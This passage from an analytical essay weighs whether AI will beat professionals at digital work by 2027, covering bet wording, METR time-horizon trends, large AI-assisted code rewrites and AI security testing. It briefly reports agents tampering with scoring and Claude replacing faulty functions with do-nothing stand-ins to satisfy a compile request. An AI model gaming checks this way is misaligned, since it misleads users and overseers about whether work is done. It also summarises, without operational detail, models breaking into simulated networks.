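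The bet is both harder and easier than Musk's forecast. A typical novelist doesn't write Pulitzer-calibre books, so tasks 7 to 9 go well beyond the broad reading. AI could do the other seven tasks but fail those three, and Brundage would lose the bet. Some of the standards are also absolute. An AI that wrote code with a tenth as many bugs as the best human team's would be superhuman, but its code still wouldn't be bug-free. The bet also caps costs and rules out using ten entirely separate systems, while Musk's wording includes neither restriction.

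In other respects it is much less demanding. Two failures are allowed, several of the tasks only require AI to match people, and none covers accounting, customer support, design or security testing. Musk could therefore be wrong on either reading even if Brundage wins. If Brundage loses because AI can't write a great novel or screenplay, that would be strong evidence against the strict reading but very weak evidence against the broad one.

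### Wording from forecasting sites

No large forecasting site, including Kalshi and Polymarket, seems to have an open question on Musk's exact forecast. Metaculus, where users give probabilities instead of placing bets, has a related question, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Its forecasters favoured Marcus in early 2025, but the question can only be as good a test of Musk's claim as the bet is.

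The most useful wording for the strict reading comes from Manifold's coding question *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, which requires AI to be better than any living human developer. A commenter there points out that the comparison is with professional software development, not coding competitions. The same wording would work for accounting or translation if the profession were changed.

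Other questions measure something different from what Musk predicted. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* has a clear threshold and an official source, the leaderboard for a benchmark of freelance projects. But a project counts if a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the human standard, so the AI only has to match people. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* requires AI systems to be on sale, in use at scale and doing the work without people, so it could resolve "no" because companies were slow to adopt them. In Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, an AI that is slower than a person could count if it is cheap enough, which is a reasonable standard for hiring but not for judging who does better work.

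### What could spoil the verdict

If a model's training text includes the test questions and their answers, a high score may reflect memory. Under an earlier bet, described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad counted only if the problems were clearly not in the training data. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, which largely prevents this. For most office work, the test's organisers would have to commission new examples.

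Even without a leak, developers can tune a system to a known test. A reader of Marcus and Brundage raised this problem with their bet, saying that companies are racing to be first to beat each new test and will game it if they can. Fixed tests also become obsolete quickly. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which had come out only in March. A benchmark chosen now might be too easy to be useful by December 2027. The best protection is to publish the full list of task types in advance but draw the sample by public lottery after the deadline, when the systems can no longer change. Developers could then prepare only by making their systems better at everything on the list, which is what Musk predicted.

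The software around a model can matter as much as the model. A Hacker News user called intenex complained that the ARC-AGI-3 scorecard listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% but included an estimate of about 30% with different supporting software. Developers should be free to choose the set-up, within the budget, because the forecast is about what AI can do, and poor tools would hide some of that. The professionals competing against the AI should work in their own field, with their usual tools and enough time. They should also earn a bonus for winning, because they may not try very hard at a dull exercise for a flat fee.

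Graders can be biased without meaning to be. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* found Marcus's marking of his own 2024 forecasts "somewhat debatable" and planned to go by general consensus instead, while staying out of the betting. Litt judged a bet he was party to, though he ruled against himself. For AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the staff member who decided which answers were right kept his own name off the leaderboard. AI graders have other problems. Cotra delegated much of her scoring to two models, one of which at first marked her forecast about AI making a coherent four-minute film as met. When she asked for the best examples, they were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Human specialists who don't know which work is the AI's would be better, though they may guess from the style.

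Finally, some of the evidence will arrive after 2027. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), a question about robotaxis, closes at the end of 2026 and is due for a verdict two months later. Comparing AI with professionals on 300 types of task would take longer, so a verdict around the end of June 2028 seems more realistic. Developers would have to deposit a fixed copy of each system with the judges by 31 December 2027, or at least guarantee access to an unchanged version. A result published in May 2028 would then count if it came from one of those copies, set up within the agreed budget, but not if it came from a model that finished training in February 2028.

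## What do measurements of task length show, and how far would the trend reach?

Musk's forecast can't be fully tested until 2028, but one measurement gives a rough idea of how fast AI is improving at digital work. METR, a non-profit research group, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. It calls this length a time horizon. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. If they keep growing at the latest reported pace, by Musk's deadline agents will have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about five months.

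### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these specialists average about five years of relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. Tasks usually get about four attempts, according to the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks they studied, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

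Next, METR has an agent attempt each of the same tasks six times, and a program checks whether each run succeeded. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring.

Longer tasks are usually harder for agents, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

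ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is where log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is where log₂ *t* = (α − ln 4)/β.

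OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply a β of about 0.56, so GPT-5's odds of success fell by a little over 40% each time the task doubled in length. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would have been 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

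Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to be the length of time the agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Developers can't reach a long horizon by stringing short tasks together, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

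METR's human experts also haven't seen the code before, can't ask the colleague who wrote it, and don't know the client's past complaints. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR gives two more reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job. First, most of its tasks are in software, machine learning and security. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Second, its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents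 did worse on METR's messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

### The update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). An expanded set included 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

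*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results on a new set of much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is much less certain than GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes.

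METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and staff who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but models have improved somewhat. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

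Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness with a different test. In *TASTE*, they collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time.

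Models probably lag on judgment partly because of how developers train them. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. It is much harder to use for teaching a model to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

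### Extending the trend to the end of 2027

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a starting value of *H*₀ grows in *t* months to

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026, sixteen months before Musk's deadline. If the task horizon was then one working week, or about 40 hours, and doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.4 times by the deadline and reach about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, it would double only about 2.3 times and reach about 195 hours, or five weeks.

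The starting value fits METR's earlier results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the previous set of tasks. Reaching 40 hours a little over nine months later implies one doubling every 3.2 months. However, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is equally uncertain, its true horizon could be from 21 to 91 hours, and the projected 870 hours becomes a range of about 460 to 2,000 hours.

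The doubling time matters even more. The table starts from 40 hours and uses four of METR's estimates of it. Its last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays about 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

| Doubling time | Basis | 50% horizon at end of 2027 | 80% horizon at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, previous tasks | 1,800 hours | 330 hours |
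| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 870 hours | 160 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, previous tasks | 530 hours | 96 hours |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 195 hours | 36 hours |

Growth could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were recently improving nearly twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in that assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She has underestimated progress before, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already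 felt "much too conservative" a month later. But some of the recent growth probably came from developers rapidly spending more on reinforcement learning, and they can't keep multiplying that spending for ever.

Even a 50% horizon of 870 hours, or about five months of work, would not establish Musk's claim, because the agent would still fail at half of the tasks of that length. If its reliability fell with task length as GPT-5's does, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three hours. That shorter limit matters more for work like payroll, which has to be right every time.

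The figure would also apply only to tasks like METR's. A horizon a hundred times shorter in some other field would be under nine hours, and one a thousand times shorter would be 52 minutes. Both gaps are plausible, because METR expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

Most importantly, METR's automatic scoring shows whether an agent completed a task, not whether it did the work better than a person. An AI that failed half of the very long tasks wouldn't necessarily be worse than people, who also fail some of them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes a calculation in which Claude had roughly caught up with METR's human testers. Its author warned against reading much into the number in the title, because METR had acknowledged that the testers had little incentive to do well.

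### How solid is the curve?

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, and found that it barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

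This mostly changes the estimates for older models, whose horizons fell between two and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the systems' estimated ability directly, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. Their warning about longer tasks matters more for Musk's forecast. The tasks they studied were up to about 30 hours long, and they see no prior reason to expect the same pattern beyond that. A small improvement in AI could extend the horizon from 40 hours to 870 if difficulty hardly rises over that range, but if difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while AI keeps improving at the same rate.

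*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats METR's curve as a convenient description of the data, not an explanation of how AI fails. This caution is fair, but the choice of curve may not matter much within the range of the data. On a collection of mathematical programming problems, a different curve gave similar horizons and ranked the models in roughly the same order.

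The human times are another weak point. METR treats each one as exact, even when it comes from a handful of people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a shift by a factor of 2.3 would change the date when AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

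ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and correcting for this could change the doubling time. METR would have to release more data about its testers to settle the question.

An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, objected that 14 tasks had "ruled AI discourse in 2025" and that their topics were public, so a developer could unintentionally train a model for them. The larger sets of tasks have mostly resolved the first problem, but the second remains wherever outsiders can tell what METR is testing.

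### What happens on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks its researchers give them each day. Its latest estimates are in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

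These rates are far below what a 40-hour horizon would suggest. If each band is placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of the kind METR uses gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October. The March figures give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. If that pace continued to the end of 2027, agents would complete about half of tasks that take 17 hours, or two working days. A curve through two points is crude, but the 17-hour estimate would have to be about 50 times too low to match 870 hours.

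Better models may not account for all of the improvement since March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. They may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's claims can sound stronger than its success rates. In a September post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October rates suggest that an agent can do some tasks of that length but fails at most of them.

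The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these figures to argue against extrapolating METR's chart at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the figures with similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal's summary. Naam estimated that METR's chart would predict horizons for the same companies' models 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. By his reckoning, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

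Naam lists three objections from his critics. One concerns his use of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, to estimate METR horizons. The index may not be ideal for that, but the gap remains without it. If GPT-5's ratio still holds, METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra suggests an 80% horizon of a little over seven hours, about 27 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

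Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, which would count in Musk's favour. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, which Naam calls irresponsible. But for its lead alone to close a 27-fold gap, Anthropic would have to be about 17 months ahead at METR's latest pace. That is hard to believe when the companies release competing models within weeks of each other.

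The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is the strongest. METR checks its tasks before using them, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to find an improvement that nobody could find. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks would raise the October estimate from 16 minutes to about 33, but the horizon on real work would still be less than a tenth of what METR's results suggest.

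Naam is therefore right that AI does much worse on the work researchers hand over to it than on tidy tasks of the same length. Faisal reports that OpenAI also acknowledged this about METR's original tasks. Naam's title goes too far, though, since METR had long warned that its horizons don't carry over to ordinary jobs. There is the same kind of gap at Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that score highest on its index.

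### Which results would count at the end of 2027?

A 50% horizon of 870 hours on automatically scored software tasks would be only weak evidence for Musk's forecast. METR's trend already predicts it, and AI could easily reach it while remaining worse than people at work that needs judgment. It would be much better evidence if AI succeeded more often than professionals at every length of task, with the professionals doing the same tasks, well paid and without AI. METR would also have to find that AI was better than people at its judgment tasks, and other researchers would have to find the same outside software.

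A horizon still below 195 hours at the end of 2027 would be evidence against Musk's forecast, because progress would have fallen behind even the older, slower trend in one of AI's best fields. But professionals might also fail at half of the tasks that take five weeks, so the short horizon would refute the forecast only if professionals did better than AI on the same tasks.

METR's judgment tasks could settle the strict reading more directly. Designing an evaluation is a digital task, so the strict reading would be false if METR's staff, without knowing who designed each one, still preferred the best human-designed evaluations to the best that AI could produce. Refuting the broad reading would take failures across a wider range of work. The most useful figure would be how often agents complete ordinary delegated tasks of four to eight hours, which OpenAI put at 35% in October 2026. If companies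 in several industries found in December 2027 that agents still failed at a fifth of such tasks, and that ordinary staff could complete most of the ones agents failed, it would be very hard to argue that AI was better than typical professionals at nearly all digital work.

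## Is AI already better than people at coding and security testing?

AI already beats the best human programmers in programming contests, and it can translate a large program from one programming language to another far faster than a human team. There is much less evidence that it beats professionals at deciding what software should do, designing it and maintaining it for years. In security testing, AI can now break into simulated company networks that specialists built to be difficult, but testers rarely have human specialists attempt the same networks for comparison.

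### Why results are easier to check in these fields

Coding and security testing suit reinforcement learning well because they contain many verifiable tasks, meaning ones that a computer can check quickly. For example, it can check whether new code passes its tests or whether an attempted break-in reaches its target. An agent can also use these checks while it works, running the tests, seeing what failed and trying again before anyone looks at the result.

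The same checks make progress easy to measure, but they cover only what the people who wrote them thought to test. Code can pass every test and still be slow, hard for the next programmer to understand, or different from what the customer wanted. AI's measured results in these two fields therefore probably look better than its work as a whole.

### Programming contests

Contests give the clearest comparison between AI and people, because everyone gets the same new problems and a computer scores the answers. The table shows how OpenAI's systems have done in them since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

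| Contest | OpenAI's result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 | Just missed a bronze medal | 49th percentile |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | Gold-medal score | Behind five of 330 contestants |
| AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, 2025 | Second place | Lost to one person |
| ICPC World Finals (university teams), 2025 | All 12 problems | Would have come first |
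| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, 2026 | All five problems, 8,300 points | Best human scored 4,300 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, which would have placed it second among university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025). By the 2026 AtCoder finals, the gap between AI and people was much wider. No human finalist solved two of the five problems. Some of the problems were also hard for OpenAI's system, which needed about three hours for one of them.

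AI meets even the strict reading of "superhuman" on tasks like the AtCoder contest. There is little reason to doubt the result, although the match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored. The system had no internet access, and the organisers offered 600,000 yen to anyone who could beat it and win the contest. One contest is limited evidence, as Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov was, but the margin here was nearly two to one, and an OpenAI researcher said the system typically solved earlier contests in under an hour.

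But contest problems are an unusual kind of programming. The competitor known as Psyho, who beat OpenAI's system in 2025, describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thought but relatively little code. Working programmers more often deal with fairly simple ideas spread over a huge amount of code that other people wrote.

### Two large rewrites

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude in May to translate Bun into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days.

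At peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year.

Claude had a lot of help from Sumner. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with it, tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Willison (2026) called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which praises Sumner's methods as well as Claude. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile (convert into a runnable program without errors), it replaced the faulty functions with stand-ins that did nothing. This satisfied the request as worded, but a good engineer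 would have known that it wasn't what he meant.

Bun was also nearly ideal for such a project. The old version defined exactly what the new one should do, and it came with about 60,000 tests that worked for either language. The tests still missed 19 regressions, or faults that the old version didn't have. In one case, Claude had used a temporary number and left a note to replace it later. This reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19 regressions. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster.

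Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. But Anthropic has used the new version in its own coding tool since June, and he reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The translation was clearly superhuman in speed, but it is harder to tell whether its quality was superhuman, because no human team did the same job. Three engineers given a year would presumably have fixed plenty of old bugs too.

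GitHub took longer over a similar project. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the company's account of rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot agent as 800,000 lines of Rust, which it says it couldn't have afforded to do before agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub checked the code with automated tests and human review, and added it in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for anyone to read closely.

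Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI with the Rust migration of GitHub Copilot's runtime (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). The engineer had a team behind him, but he estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists the project alongside rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord.

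Microsoft has advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise such large systems in months. Sumner worked faster than Microsoft's goal, at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month. But van Deursen had in mind governments and banks, whose old systems may have few tests and nobody left who remembers why the code does what it does. Bun's success is little evidence of how AI would cope with those systems.

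### Why more code isn't better code

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the company's filing to investors. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. They increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

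These figures measure the amount of code, and more code isn't necessarily better. The Rust version of Bun does much the same job as the Zig version but has about 780,000 lines compared with 535,496, though the two counts may treat comments differently. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved only about twice as fast as they did before. A shortage of computing power may partly explain why progress hasn't sped up as much as code output, but 45 times as much code is also unlikely to be 45 times as useful.

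The share of code that AI writes can also hide how much people contribute. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. AI that needs this much help may save programmers a great deal of time, but it hasn't replaced their judgment.

### Design, maintenance and vague requests

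A better measure of quality is whether a shared project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept the code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. They would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so today's would probably do better, but the benchmark score made those agents look about twice as good as the maintainers judged them to be.

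METR also ran the best-known trial that timed developers with and without AI. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Those tools are now long out of date. When METR tried to run a newer version of the trial, many developers didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. Their reluctance is good evidence that AI had become useful, but not that it programs better than they do, because developers in such a trial still choose what to ask for and what to keep.

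Most very large AI coding projects so far have had exact specifications. In March, Cotra described on Planned Obsolescence how agents had written a web browser, converted a large game to another programming language, and written a C compiler, which turns C code into a form a computer can run. Each project would have taken people weeks or months. She distinguishes these "extremely well-specified" tasks from METR's ordinary software tasks, where the same agents could complete only much shorter ones.

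Cotra also considers whether agents could handle projects of any size by dividing them up. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour bug fix among several people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If AI could reliably do 80-hour jobs, some agents could plan a larger project and assign the pieces to others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because even well-organised teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needed that understanding might itself take two months.

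In both rewrites, people had already done most of this design work, because the old program defined what each part should do and how the parts fitted together. A customer's vague request also gives agents less information than an existing program does. A shop owner who asks for "a simple booking system" may not mention that two of her staff share a room until the system has double-booked it. A good developer would ask about this, but if neither the agent nor the person writing the tests does, automatic tests won't reveal the problem.

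The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes a similar task, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The Bun translation was over 50 times as long, but it had 19 known regressions, or about one per 28,000 lines. If these were scattered at random, a 10,000-line stretch would have about a 70% chance of containing none. That is impressive but not reliable, and the estimate excludes bugs that nobody has found or that Claude copied from the old version. Sumner also gave Claude a complete working program instead of a description.

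### How testers measure security skill

The simplest measure of skill in security testing is a capture-the-flag contest, in which contestants solve puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest contests of 2025, ahead of 93% of the human entrants and one place ahead of a team ranked seventh in the world. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that such contests may soon be too easy to measure the best models. It recommends tests with active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond, although these are much more complicated and expensive to run.

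The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish by itself. AISI reported that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a weakly defended range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second one, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI had deliberately left a route into The Last Ones for models to find.

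It left no such route in its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra still took control of its target in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

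The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, and every attempt was against the same network. There was no human comparison. Some news reports contrasted the model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months AISI had spent on the network, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent that time building the network, not attacking it. A useful comparison would have professional testers attack Zero Energy under the same conditions.

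AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were switched off. That matters for public safety but not for Musk's forecast, which is about what AI can do. A set-up mistake matters more, because it made the task easier by giving the models more access than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had automatic protection but no security staff watching it. A professional who breaks into a real company has to avoid being noticed for days or weeks, which Zero Energy didn't test.

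Still, AI is improving so quickly that confident predictions of failure are unwise. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time and was surprised by the speed of progress, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so an AI could meet it and still be worse than the best human team.

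### Finding flaws in real software

The security company Irregular tests how well AI does on software that people actually use, which simulations don't show. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that testers' expectations of difficulty don't always match what is difficult for AI.

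Results also depend on how new the flaws are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to OpenAI figures relayed by the consultancy Noze. The model may have learned about some older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 39% is the better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar software.

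Booz Allen, a consulting firm, found an even bigger difference. Models did almost perfectly on a flaw the firm had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. One of the nine had correctly analysed the part of the software that contained the flaw. But this is only one flaw, and AI has found many others that people had missed.

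In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's code is public, so any specialist could have looked for them earlier. But the researchers deserve some of the credit for deciding where to look and confirming what the models found. It would also help to know how many false alarms they had to discard.

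Over two weeks, staff at AISI, which tests AI models, used several models to search a trial version of their own research platform for unsafe settings, and fixed several real problems as a result. Clients pay security testers for similar work. As with PHP, this shows that AI is useful to specialists, but not that it outperforms them.

The RSA records of September 2026 are easier to judge because anyone can check a solution by multiplying two numbers. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into the two primes that produce it. Researchers test this on a published list of such numbers, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896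 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Both results beat every result people had published, but they aren't a fair comparison of AI and people. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and Lu and Weis chose the goal and had access to many idle machines. A human team with the same machines might have set a record too. AI's contribution was to make the engineering quick enough for two people to do it separately in the same month.

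Models from several companies also entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, which shows that their skills work outside simulations. Nobody gave human testers the same targets, so these cases don't show how the models' skills compare with a professional's.

### What would settle each field by the end of 2027?

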